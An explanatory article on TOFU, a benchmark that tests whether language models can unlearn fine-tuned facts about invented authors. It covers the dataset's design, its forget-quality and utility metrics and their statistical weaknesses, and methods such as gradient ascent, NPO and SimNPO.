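# TOFU: the Task of Fictitious Unlearning as a test of forgetting in language models

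## What is TOFU, and why are its authors invented?

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark for machine unlearning in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In TOFU, the data to remove are questions and answers about authors who do not exist. A researcher trains a model on data about 200 such authors, uses an unlearning method to remove the data about a few of them, and compares the result with a model trained without the data about those few. Five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released the benchmark in January 2024. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard testbed for unlearning methods.

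### A request to be forgotten

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) start with the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A language model trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, may answer factual questions about this person correctly, and the person may want that to stop. People can ask for their data to be removed under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian act, and Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, interpret that right as extending to trained models. Deleting the article would not remove what the model learned from it, because that information is mixed in with everything else in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

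The cleanest remedy is to remove the article from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which then cannot contain anything from the article. *Machine unlearning* was first defined as a problem in a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, according to *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), and the retrained model has been the standard for comparison. Exact unlearning requires a model that performs just as the retrained one would, while approximate unlearning requires only that the weights be close to those of the retrained model. Early exact methods split the training data into shards so that a deletion required only partial retraining, but even this is too expensive for models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026).

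Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive for any company to do each time one person asks to have their data removed. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta with seven billion parameters, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain, which is about 21 years on one graphics processor. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) compare that figure with the one GPU-hour their own unlearning method needed. For larger models, the research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million on computing for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5.

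So an unlearning method has to imitate a retrained model that nobody has produced, which makes the method very hard to check. The obvious check is to compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, but unlearning is only worth doing because retraining is too expensive.

### Why not real people, or real books?

The best-known attempt before TOFU had this problem. Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a chat version of Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small, specific dataset) on the text of the books, replacing distinctive continuations with generic words as the targets. They had no retrained model to compare against, so they wrote 300 prompts with the help of GPT-4 and scored the completions for familiarity with the series. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, but the model still included Hogwarts when asked for a list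 of fictional schools. They suspected that such information came from writing about the books rather than the books themselves, but could not check because they had no access to Llama's training data. Shi and colleagues later tested the released model and got correct answers to questions such as what animal Hedwig is and what Hagrid's giant spider is called.

Those correct answers are hard to interpret. Llama's training text presumably included reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan discussion as well as the novels, in unknown amounts. A model trained on the other material but not the novels might well mention the owl too. Without such a model for comparison, nobody can tell whether the correct answers reflect failed unlearning or ordinary general knowledge.

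Maini and colleagues also question the use of targets such as former presidents, superheroes and pop stars. These figures appear throughout the training data, so it is unclear what forgetting them would mean, and because they are public figures there is less reason to try. Maini and colleagues expect real requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. Obscure real people would make a more realistic test than Harry Potter, but the tester would still have to search trillions of words of web text, much of it undisclosed, to find out what the training data included about each person.

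TOFU uses invented authors because they don't appear in a model's pretraining data. Anything the model can output about them therefore comes from the file the tester used to fine-tune it, and the tester knows how many times the model was trained on each line.

Inventing the authors also makes the missing comparison practical. Researchers start with a pretrained model that contains nothing about any of the 200 authors. They fine-tune one copy on all the authors to produce the target model, from which unlearning starts. They fine-tune another copy on all the authors except those to be forgotten to produce the retain model. Because the pretrained model contained nothing about the missing authors, the retain model is equivalent to one retrained from scratch without them, which *DP2Unlearning* (2025) gives as its reason for using the dataset. Training the retain model takes five passes through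 fewer than 4,000 short questions and answers, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards.

The equivalence depends on pretrained models having learned nothing about the invented authors. That was a safe assumption for the two models in the original paper, but the dataset has been on the public web since January 2024, and newer models may have been trained on it. Xiang and colleagues checked two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, by asking them the TOFU questions before any fine-tuning. Their answers overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the original models' answers had (0.44 and 0.37, against 0.44 and 0.36). The test showed no sign of contamination, but it could not rule it out, because the developers have not disclosed their training data.

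### Writing 200 lives with GPT-4

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote all the profiles. Maini and colleagues gave it a form stating the author's place of birth, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, and told it to make up a fitting name, an award and some book titles. It then had to write 20 questions about the author, with detailed, self-contained answers. According to the project's website, the values on the form came at random from lists that GPT-4 had also supplied. Maini and colleagues took keywords to base the titles on from two books in each genre, using a dataset of real books from the reading site Goodreads.

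The researchers chose this form after a simpler version failed. They first used a generic prompt to ask GPT-4 for 50 authors and let it choose the details. Most of the resulting authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and August was a common birth month. Their book titles used the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Most had been to university, most wrote in a style that GPT-4 called "magical", and none had written a self-help book.

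These regularities were a problem mainly because they came from GPT-4's training, and other language models, trained on similar text, may share them. A model that had never read a profile could guess 1975 and be right surprisingly often, so a correct answer would no longer show that the model remembered anything. The invented authors were supposed to prevent this by making the fine-tuning file the only source of the information.

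Random attributes break up the pattern but make the profiles less plausible. The dataset includes Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956 and known for French literature, and Nikolai Abilov, who writes African American literature. Such odd pairings are useful because they are hard to guess. Maini and colleagues judged the new profiles much more diverse after reading them and comparing word frequencies, a fairly informal check. GPT-4 still wrote every sentence, and *OBLIVIATE* (2025), which presents an unlearning method tested on TOFU, cautions that some information may leak this way and make the retain model a slightly imperfect standard.

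### The task, step by step

Maini and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, using the question as the prompt and training the model only on the words of the answer. They measured the effect with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's wording that appears, in order, in the model's answer. It rose from 0.364 to 0.985 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.440 to 0.869 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. The starting scores were this high, even though the models had never encountered the authors, because TOFU answers repeat much of the question. For example, one reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrote the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would be wrong but still match eight of the ten words.

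The person running the test then receives the forget set, which contains the questions and answers about the authors to be removed and comes in three sizes. The questions and answers about all the other authors form the retain set, which the unlearning method may also use.

| Task | Authors to forget | Questions in the forget set | Questions in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 2 | 40 | 3,960 |
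| forget05 | 10 | 200 | 3,800 |
| forget10 | 20 | 400 | 3,600 |

Xiang and colleagues chose the smallest task because it comes closest to the Wikipedia case. In practice, a developer would have to remove information about a few individuals and keep everything else.

The next step is unlearning, for which TOFU lets the amount of computation grow only in proportion to the number of examples to be forgotten. Without this limit, anyone could win every time by training the retain model and submitting it, which by design takes little computation. In their own trials, Maini and colleagues made five passes over the forget set and used at most one retain example for each forget example. For forget01, that comes to 200 forget examples and at most 200 retain examples, compared with 19,800 for training the retain model. The limit is meant to reflect real deployments, where the owner of a model on the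 scale of ChatGPT would be asked to remove a tiny part of a huge training corpus. Maini and colleagues concede that strict proportionality may not be the best way to express the limit.

At the end, the tester uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with the retain model on the forgotten authors, and measures how well the unlearned model still answers everything else. Researchers still use the procedure, but with newer models than the ones it began with. In November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) used the same splits with Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and smaller model from Meta.

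### Four sets of questions

A method that ruins the whole model will also erase its knowledge of the two authors, so the evaluation has to test what the model should still know. TOFU does this with four sets of questions, each less closely related to the deleted material than the one before.

- The **forget set** holds the questions about the authors to be removed.
- The **retain set** holds the questions about the other invented authors. It is the closest neighbour, since GPT-4 wrote both sets from the same form and the same lists of attributes. As Shkabrii and colleagues point out, a method must therefore tell the forgotten authors apart from very similar ones. They test on 400 of these questions.
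- **Real authors** is a set of 100 questions about writers who exist. The subject is similar, but the knowledge comes from pretraining and not from the TOFU file.
- **World facts** consists of 117 general-knowledge questions that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.

Maini and colleagues call this a "gradient of relevance". Related knowledge seems to share weights inside a model, so damage should be worst near the forgotten authors and fade with distance. Testers can use the three outer sets to measure how far it has spread. Maini and colleagues mention that it can spread far enough for a model that unlearns the invented biographies to give wrong answers to biographical questions about Barack Obama.

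### What the designers left out

TOFU covers only part of what people mean by unlearning, and Maini and colleagues list what it omits. It tests whether a model can forget everything about a person. Removing one fact, such as an old address, while keeping the rest is a different problem, which they put off because nobody yet knew how to make a model forget a whole person. Shkabrii and colleagues have since built a test for it, with 1,024 invented people who each have an occupation and a university major. A method must delete the occupations of 256 of them without losing what the model knows about majors.

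Maini and colleagues also exclude training a model out of toxic or dangerous habits. Some researchers call this unlearning, but they leave it to the field of alignment and keep to the right to be forgotten. They exclude methods that work through the prompt too, such as giving a model instructions or examples that make it act as if it had forgotten someone. These methods suit customers who cannot change the weights of a model they rent, but the weights still hold the information, so the person who asked to be forgotten gains no real privacy.

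A real request would also arrive without a forget set. Someone would first have to find every passage about the person in the training data, then choose suitable material the model should retain. TOFU supplies both sets because Maini and colleagues reasoned that methods still had plenty of room to improve even with this help. They suggest that a later version could forbid use of the original retain set.

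TOFU's most important omission for the Wikipedia case is pretraining. The model learned the private individual's details during pretraining, among trillions of other words, but it learns about TOFU's fictitious authors afterwards, in a short, concentrated course of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation "by design", since it lets them control the model's exposure to the authors and train the retain model with little compute. Xiang and colleagues warn that knowledge from the two stages may respond differently to unlearning.

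## How does TOFU measure whether a model has forgotten?

TOFU scores a model on forget quality, which compares it with the retain model on the removed authors, and on model utility, which measures how well it does on everything else. Both scores depend on three measurements made for each question: the probability the model assigns to the right answer, how much of that answer it writes out, and how the right answer's probability compares with that of wrong answers.

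### Scoring a single answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Maini and colleagues correct for length by taking a root:

length-adjusted probability = P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

Here q is the question, a is the answer and |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.006 has a length-adjusted probability of 0.6, which is roughly the probability of a typical token in it. The questions about real authors and world facts are treated as multiple choice, so the tester divides the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of all the options.

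ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer when the model always picks the most probable next token.

A model can stop giving an answer while still assigning it a high probability. In *About the evaluation metric of Forget Quality*, the GitHub user LetheSec posted results for a Llama-2-7B model that an unlearning method had trained to reply that it did not know about 20 of the fictitious authors. ROUGE-L recall on the forget set had fallen to 0.08, but the length-adjusted probability of the right answers was still 0.77. Maini and colleagues call this an "illusion of forgetting". A right answer can also lose most of its probability but remain the most likely one, so the model keeps giving it.

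Even when both numbers are low, the model may still favour the truth over a falsehood. A method could make every sentence about an author improbable and leave the true ones less improbable than the rest. The truth ratio is meant to expose this:

truth ratio = (average length-adjusted probability of five wrong answers) ÷ (length-adjusted probability of a paraphrased right answer)

GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and the wrong answers. The wrong answers keep the sentence's form but change the fact. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

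For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrased right answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer has "Romance" in its place. With made-up probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answers, on average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After unlearning | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

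The length adjustment makes the change look smaller than it is. If every answer is ten tokens long, adjusted probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 mean that the full right answer is about 1,000 times (2^10) as probable as a typical wrong one. After unlearning, it is only about twice as probable.

TOFU judges a model's truth ratios against those of the retain model rather than a fixed value of 1, since a model that has never encountered Montenegro may still lean towards Historical Fiction, perhaps because of how GPT-4 phrased the alternatives. Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, call forget quality highly sensitive to the choice of reference answers.

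### Model utility

To measure what the model still knows, the tester takes all three measurements on the retain set, the real authors and the world facts, which makes nine scores. A low truth ratio is good here, since the model should prefer right answers, so Maini and colleagues convert it to 1 minus the truth ratio, with a floor of zero. They then combine the nine scores s₁ to s₉ in a harmonic mean:

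model utility = 9 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

Model utility is a harmonic mean, so one very bad score lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary mean. Suppose that eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05. The ordinary mean is 0.72, which would make the model look healthy. For the harmonic mean, the reciprocals of the eight good scores add up to 10 and the reciprocal of the bad one is 20, so model utility is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.30. If any score is zero, model utility is zero.

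Even good models have a utility well below 1. LetheSec trained a model to plead ignorance and measured its utility at 0.62, although its ROUGE-L recall was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three sets. Its multiple-choice probabilities (0.42 and 0.45) and converted truth ratios (0.48 to 0.59) lowered the score. A model with a utility of 0.6 may therefore have little or no damage, so the score is more useful when compared with the target model's.

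### Forget quality

To measure forget quality, the tester computes a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model, and compares the two sets of ratios using a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each model, the tester plots the share of truth ratios at or below each value, which gives a curve rising from 0 to 1. The test statistic, D, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. For example, if 60% of the unlearned model's truth ratios are below 0.6, compared with 30% of the retain model's, D is at least 0.3.

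The test turns D into a p-value: the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Forget quality is that p-value. In their appendix, Maini and colleagues give the rule for rejecting the idea of a common distribution at significance level α, with n truth ratios from one model and m from the other:

D > √(−½ · ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(n · m))

Both models answer the same questions, so m equals n and the second root becomes √(2/n). The p-value is the α at which the two sides are equal. Squaring gives D² = −ln(α/2)/n, and solving for α gives

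p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

The number of questions is in the exponent, so the same gap produces very different scores on the three tasks.

| Task | Questions | Forget quality when D = 0.2 | Gap at which forget quality falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| forget05 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| forget10 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A method that leaves a gap of 0.2 from the retain model passes comfortably on forget01 but fails badly on forget10, so scores from different task sizes are not comparable. Even two scores for forget10 may not be comparable, because the original code apparently tested only 300 of the 400 questions. The gaps that LetheSec reported for that task are all multiples of 1/300, and *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*, a discussion on TOFU's code repository, links to a results folder labelled "ds_size300".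 For a gap of 0.2, testing 300 questions instead of 400 raises the score from 0.0000002 to 0.00001.

Maini and colleagues wanted to detect any difference in the shape of the distribution, so they decided against the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, which mainly compare averages or medians. They rejected raw probability as the quantity to compare because two retain models trained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though neither was trained on the forgotten data. The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition had compared hundreds of unlearned and retrained models point by point, which would take far too much computation with language models.

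### What a high p-value means

Forget quality is a p-value. A low p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ, but a high one means only that the test failed to find a difference. Maini and colleagues describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the distributions are the same, which a p-value cannot provide. In the documentation for SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a standard Python function for this test, an example with a p-value of 0.54 leads only to the conclusion that "we cannot reject the null hypothesis".

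With 40 questions, the test can miss substantial differences, because a gap of nearly 0.3 between the two curves still passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. Ranking methods by their high p-values makes little sense. When two sets of independent numbers come from the same distribution, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is no better than 0.4. The test also pools the questions, so the two curves would still coincide if an unlearned model had a low truth ratio on one question and a high one on another, while the retain model had the reverse.

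### Forgetting too much

D is an absolute gap, so forget quality drops whether the unlearned model's truth ratios are lower or higher than the retain model's. Much lower ratios suggest that the information is still there, while much higher ones mean that the model now favours wrong answers, which a model that had never learned the information would not be expected to do. This is called over-unlearning, and an observer can use it to infer that something was removed.

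D reaches its maximum of 1 when every truth ratio from one model is higher than every truth ratio from the other. The approximation above is inaccurate in this case, but the exact p-value is easy to calculate. If both collections came from the same distribution, every way of dividing the 2n ranked values equally between the models would be equally likely, and only two of those ways would separate them completely. The p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n items from 2n, which is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for 200 questions and 1.1 × 10⁻²³⁹ for 400. Either figure in a results table means that the two models' truth ratios did not overlap at all. An untouched target model scores about 10⁻¹⁹ on forget10, so a method that scores 10⁻²³⁹ has moved the model further from the retain model.

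### Did the measure pass its own tests?

Maini and colleagues listed requirements for a sound test and checked them on Llama-2-7B. The simplest was that retain models should match one another. They compared the three retain models in pairs, on authors that both had learned and on authors that neither had, and all six p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. These are higher than chance would suggest for independent samples, probably because both models answer the same questions, which makes their curves more similar.

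They also compared the retain models with the target model before unlearning, the pretrained model before fine-tuning, and a model with random weights.

| Model compared with the retain model | Questions about | Expected p-value | forget10 | forget05 | forget01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Retained authors | High | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Target | Forgotten authors | Low | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
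| Pretrained | Retained authors | Low | 9.2 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻³² | 4.1 × 10⁻³² |
| Pretrained | Forgotten authors | High | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Random | Retained authors | Low | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Random | Forgotten authors | High | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

Two rows of these results do not match expectations, although the paper presents them all as doing so. The pretrained model should have matched the retain model on the forgotten authors, because neither had learned anything about them. It failed at the 0.05 threshold on forget10 and forget05, and passed only on forget01. It passed there more because the sample was small than because the models were similar. By the formula above, the gap was about 0.25 on forget01, compared with about 0.15 on the two larger tasks. The random model failed on all three tasks.

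The pretrained model's failure shows that a model can get a poor forget quality without holding any information about the forgotten authors, because its training differed from the retain model's in some other way. The retain model was trained for five passes on thousands of answers about other invented authors, all in GPT-4's style, which presumably changes the probabilities it assigns to any sentence of that kind, true or false. The pretrained model had no such training.

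### Gibberish

Maini and colleagues warn that a model could score well on forget quality without resembling a retrained model. A model that outputs random words may give similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios could resemble those of the retain model. Some models in their trials did break down into random words. Asked about the next step in the career of Raven Marais, an invented author, one wrote of a series "behind running running running".

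Producing gibberish does not guarantee a high score. The random model in the table produces only gibberish, and it scored terribly. Its random weights make every token about equally improbable, so its truth ratios should cluster tightly around 1, while the retain model's are more spread out. A half-ruined model could still have truth ratios close to the retain model's by accident, and Maini and colleagues found damaged models that came very close.

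The TOFU paper says forget quality should be read together with model utility. If a model writes nonsense on other subjects as well, its model utility is very low, and a plot of the two scores would reveal the problem. However, model utility includes no questions from the forget set, so a model that writes nonsense only about the forgotten authors could do well on both scores. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared code library for unlearning benchmarks, covers this case by adding a classifier that judges whether the model's answers on the forget set look like gibberish.

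### How much depends on luck?

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. Researchers often train one target model and start every unlearning run from it. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) tested forget01 with five target models, all based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that differed only in their training seed. For some methods, including gradient ascent (which trains the model to make the forget set's answers less likely), the scores covered nearly the full range of both model utility and forget quality.

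Repeating the unlearning step many times does not solve this. If a researcher trains I target models and runs the method J times on each, the variance of the average score is

(training variance + unlearning variance ÷ J) ÷ I

More runs from the same target model shrink only the unlearning term. Training more target models shrinks both terms, and in this case each model took about ten minutes.

Five seeds on the smallest task are too few to show how large the effect is in general. Some spread in forget quality is expected because it is a p-value based on only 40 questions. That explanation does not apply to model utility, which is not a p-value. A small difference between two methods in a single run on forget01 is weak evidence that one is better.

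### Three versions of the truth ratio

Researchers have also changed the truth ratio. Users discussing TOFU on its repository noticed that the released code differed from the paper. The code averaged the wrong answers' log-probabilities, which gives a geometric mean, while the paper uses an arithmetic mean. For the multiple-choice questions, it used length-adjusted probabilities instead of the raw ones in the paper's formula. On the forget set, it replaced the truth ratio R with the smaller of R and 1/R. When one user's results did not match a published figure, one of TOFU's authors replied that the team had fixed a bug in the original implementation and would post a revision.

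Dorna and colleagues describe the folded version as suited to privacy. To measure how much the model knows, they replace it with the probability of the right answer divided by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. They use this version in a comparison of 12 unlearning metrics. Forgetting lowers its value, whereas it raises the value of the original.

| | Original, R | Folded, min(R, 1/R) | Dorna and colleagues, 1/(1 + R) |
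|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer twice as probable as wrong ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Both equally probable | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers twice as probable as the right one | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Switching between the original truth ratio and the version from Dorna and colleagues would not change D, because one always falls as the other rises. Folding can change D. A model that prefers wrong answers exactly as strongly as the retain model prefers right ones gets the same folded truth ratio, so the test cannot distinguish the two models. Folding also explains why one user in the discussion found an average of 0.76, rather than something closer to 1, for a Phi model that had never been trained on the authors. Folding turns every departure from 1, in either direction, into a value below 1, so the average can reach 1 only if the ratio is 1 for every question.

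The name "forget quality" does not always refer to the same test. LetheSec found that the repository for another unlearning method compared the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with its truth ratios on the retain set, and counted a larger difference as better. When LetheSec scored that repository's models with TOFU's test, all of them did poorly, with p-values of about 10⁻¹⁴ or less.

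## How well have unlearning methods done on TOFU?

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods in 2024, and all of them failed. Later methods have passed the forget-quality test, even when removing 20 authors, but they also damage the model's knowledge of the authors it should retain. Which method performs best depends heavily on the scoring and tuning.

### Four baselines

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to each token of the right answer. In the table, L(F) is the loss on the forget set and L(R) is the loss on the retain set.

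| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(F) |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) |
| KL minimisation | −L(F) + divergence from the target model on the retain set |
| Preference optimisation | L(R) + loss on forget-set questions paired with "I don't know" answers |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, and nothing in its objective protects the rest of the model. Gradient difference adds normal training on the other invented authors. KL minimisation protects them in another way, by keeping the model's next-token predictions close to those of the target model. (KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

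Preference optimisation trains the model to reply with one of 100 phrases such as "I'm not sure". It doesn't train the model to make the right answer less likely, so the model can stop giving an answer while still assigning it a high probability. The name comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Maini and colleagues tried DPO, found it unstable, and switched to plain fine-tuning on the new replies.

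The TOFU paper ran each method on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 for five epochs (passes over the forget set), with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 questions. On forget01, five epochs is only about six full batches. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ barely changed the weights.

### The first results

No baseline reached the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on forget01. The Llama models never scored above 0.01 and the Phi models stayed below 0.001, though model utility hardly changed. Doubling the training to ten epochs on Phi-1.5 did not bring any method up to the threshold.

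On the two larger tasks, some runs reached a high forget quality, but by then the models were useless. Some models wrote gibberish on all four question sets after only two epochs. Training on the retain set helped, though not steadily. With gradient difference and preference optimisation, utility first dropped sharply as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality fell again.

When Maini and colleagues ran gradient difference on forget05 with Llama-2-7B, ROUGE-L recall fell most on the retain set, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts, which was the order they had expected. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, ran the same method on the chat version of the model and found the same order. Recall fell from 0.98 to 0.42 on the retain set, 0.93 to 0.59 on real authors, and 0.91 to 0.88 on world facts. With gradient ascent, recall fell to zero on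 all three.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blamed the collapse on gradient ascent itself. Its objective has no minimum, because a probability can always go lower. The gradient also stays about as large after the model has forgotten the answer, so every further step moves the weights away from their starting values without any more useful forgetting.

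Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as the worse answer in a DPO pair and leaves out the better one. Let r be the probability of the full answer under the current model divided by its probability under the target model. The loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

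w = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

The ratio starts at 1, so the weight does too, and both shrink as the model loses the answer. With β at 0.1 and an answer of 40 tokens, the weight changes like this:

| Full answer's probability, relative to the target model | Length-adjusted probability, relative to the target model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.32 | 0.02 |

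As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that the weight slows the model's drift for a simple classifier, under certain conditions on the data. The distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. This drift is slow enough that the exact stopping point matters much less.

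"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests NPO on TOFU with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, training for ten epochs and averaging over five seeds. On forget01, all three versions of NPO had near-perfect forget quality. On forget05, only NPO methods had forget quality above 0.05. On forget10, NPO combined with the retain loss was the only method that stayed above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. The model trained this way answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences that had TOFU's usual style but the wrong facts, as a retain model might.

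Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as utility, but forget quality fell again as the weight rose to 5. The researchers suspect that training on the retain set preserves the style of the answers while NPO removes the facts.

Zhang and colleagues then tried removing far more authors than the original tasks do. NPO with the retain loss passed when they removed 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, but weighting the retain loss five times as heavily raised that above 0.05. With a weight of 12, it passed even at 90%, with utility above 0.55. These tests are less demanding than they sound, because they still measured forget quality only on the questions in forget10, which cover 20 of the 180 authors removed in the 90% task.

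Zhang and colleagues also weakened the comparison with the baselines by plotting each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. Finding that epoch requires the retain model, which a developer with a real deletion request would not have. Choosing the best epoch may explain why some baselines passed on forget01 in their tests after failing in the original paper. Gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply, so checks at other times could have missed the peak. NPO benefits less from this choice because its forget quality levelled off.

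### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on NPO, argued that comparing the model with its original version causes problems. The target model has memorized some answers much better than others. NPO lowers each answer's probability relative to its starting value, so it may push a weakly memorized answer far lower than necessary and leave a well-memorized one too high. The weights NPO gives to the examples' gradients also all start at 1, which makes the first epoch close to gradient ascent and reduces utility early on.

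Their evidence comes from splitting the forget05 questions. NPO's forget quality was close to zero on the strongly memorised ones. They also report a forget quality of 0.58 for the half with shorter answers and 0.81 for the half with longer ones, but this difference is much weaker evidence because both scores are well above the passing threshold.

SimNPO removes the target model from the formula. With p as the length-adjusted probability of the answer, the same quantity that TOFU measures, the loss in its usual form is the average of

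(2/β) · log(1 + p^β)

and the weight on each answer's gradient becomes

w = 2p^β ÷ (1 + p^β) × 1/|a|

Now, answers that are still probable get a larger weight from the first step. Short answers also get a larger weight, because of the division by the number of tokens |a|. Fan and colleagues wanted this because they had found short answers harder to remove.

Their results on forget05, averaged over five runs with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, look very good on TOFU's two main scores but less good in the last column.

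| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L recall on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retain | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" training | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

NPO and SimNPO both pass the forgetting test easily, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.99 is no reason to prefer SimNPO. But recall on the authors that the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.98 to 0.47. The new score is closer to 0.36, which Llama-2-7B scored before it had learned anything about them, simply by repeating words from the question. Rewording may explain part of the drop, but NPO also reduced the length-adjusted probability of the right answers from 0.99 to 0.51.

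Model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, even though the model became much worse at answering questions about the other 190 authors. Six of utility's nine component scores come from real authors and world facts, and several of those rose. The probability score for real authors, for example, rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

Suppressing fewer words can limit such damage. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words reveal the answer. Some newer methods first pick out the words that carry the unwanted information, then unlearn those and retrain the model on the rest of the sentence.

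### New code and newer models

By early 2025, researchers were comparing methods across incompatible code. For instance, the formula for NPO in the TOFU code differed from the one in the code for MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. In February 2025 a new repository, locuslab's *open-unlearning* (2024), replaced TOFU's original code, which its maintainers no longer update. Dorna and colleagues describe the new library in *OpenUnlearning*.

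The library includes 16 models fine-tuned on TOFU, so researchers can skip the training stage. For each of four base models, it has a target model and three retain models, one for each task size. The base models are Llama-3.2 with one and three billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with eight billion, and a re-created Llama-2-7B. An experiment with the smallest model takes about 15 minutes.

TOFU asks the same questions in evaluation as in training, which may inflate scores, so Dorna and colleagues used paraphrased questions in their comparison. They also generated more invented data with the original GPT-4 prompts and kept it out of training. Testers need such held-out data for membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a model was trained on a given text.

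Dorna and colleagues built the library around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge) because these were the most cited and most used unlearning benchmarks. They counted nine unlearning algorithms in the June 2025 version of their paper and 13 in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Other researchers have extended TOFU. PISTOL, released in 2024, adds relationships between the invented entities so that researchers can study whether a well-connected entity is harder to remove.

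### Eight methods in one ranking

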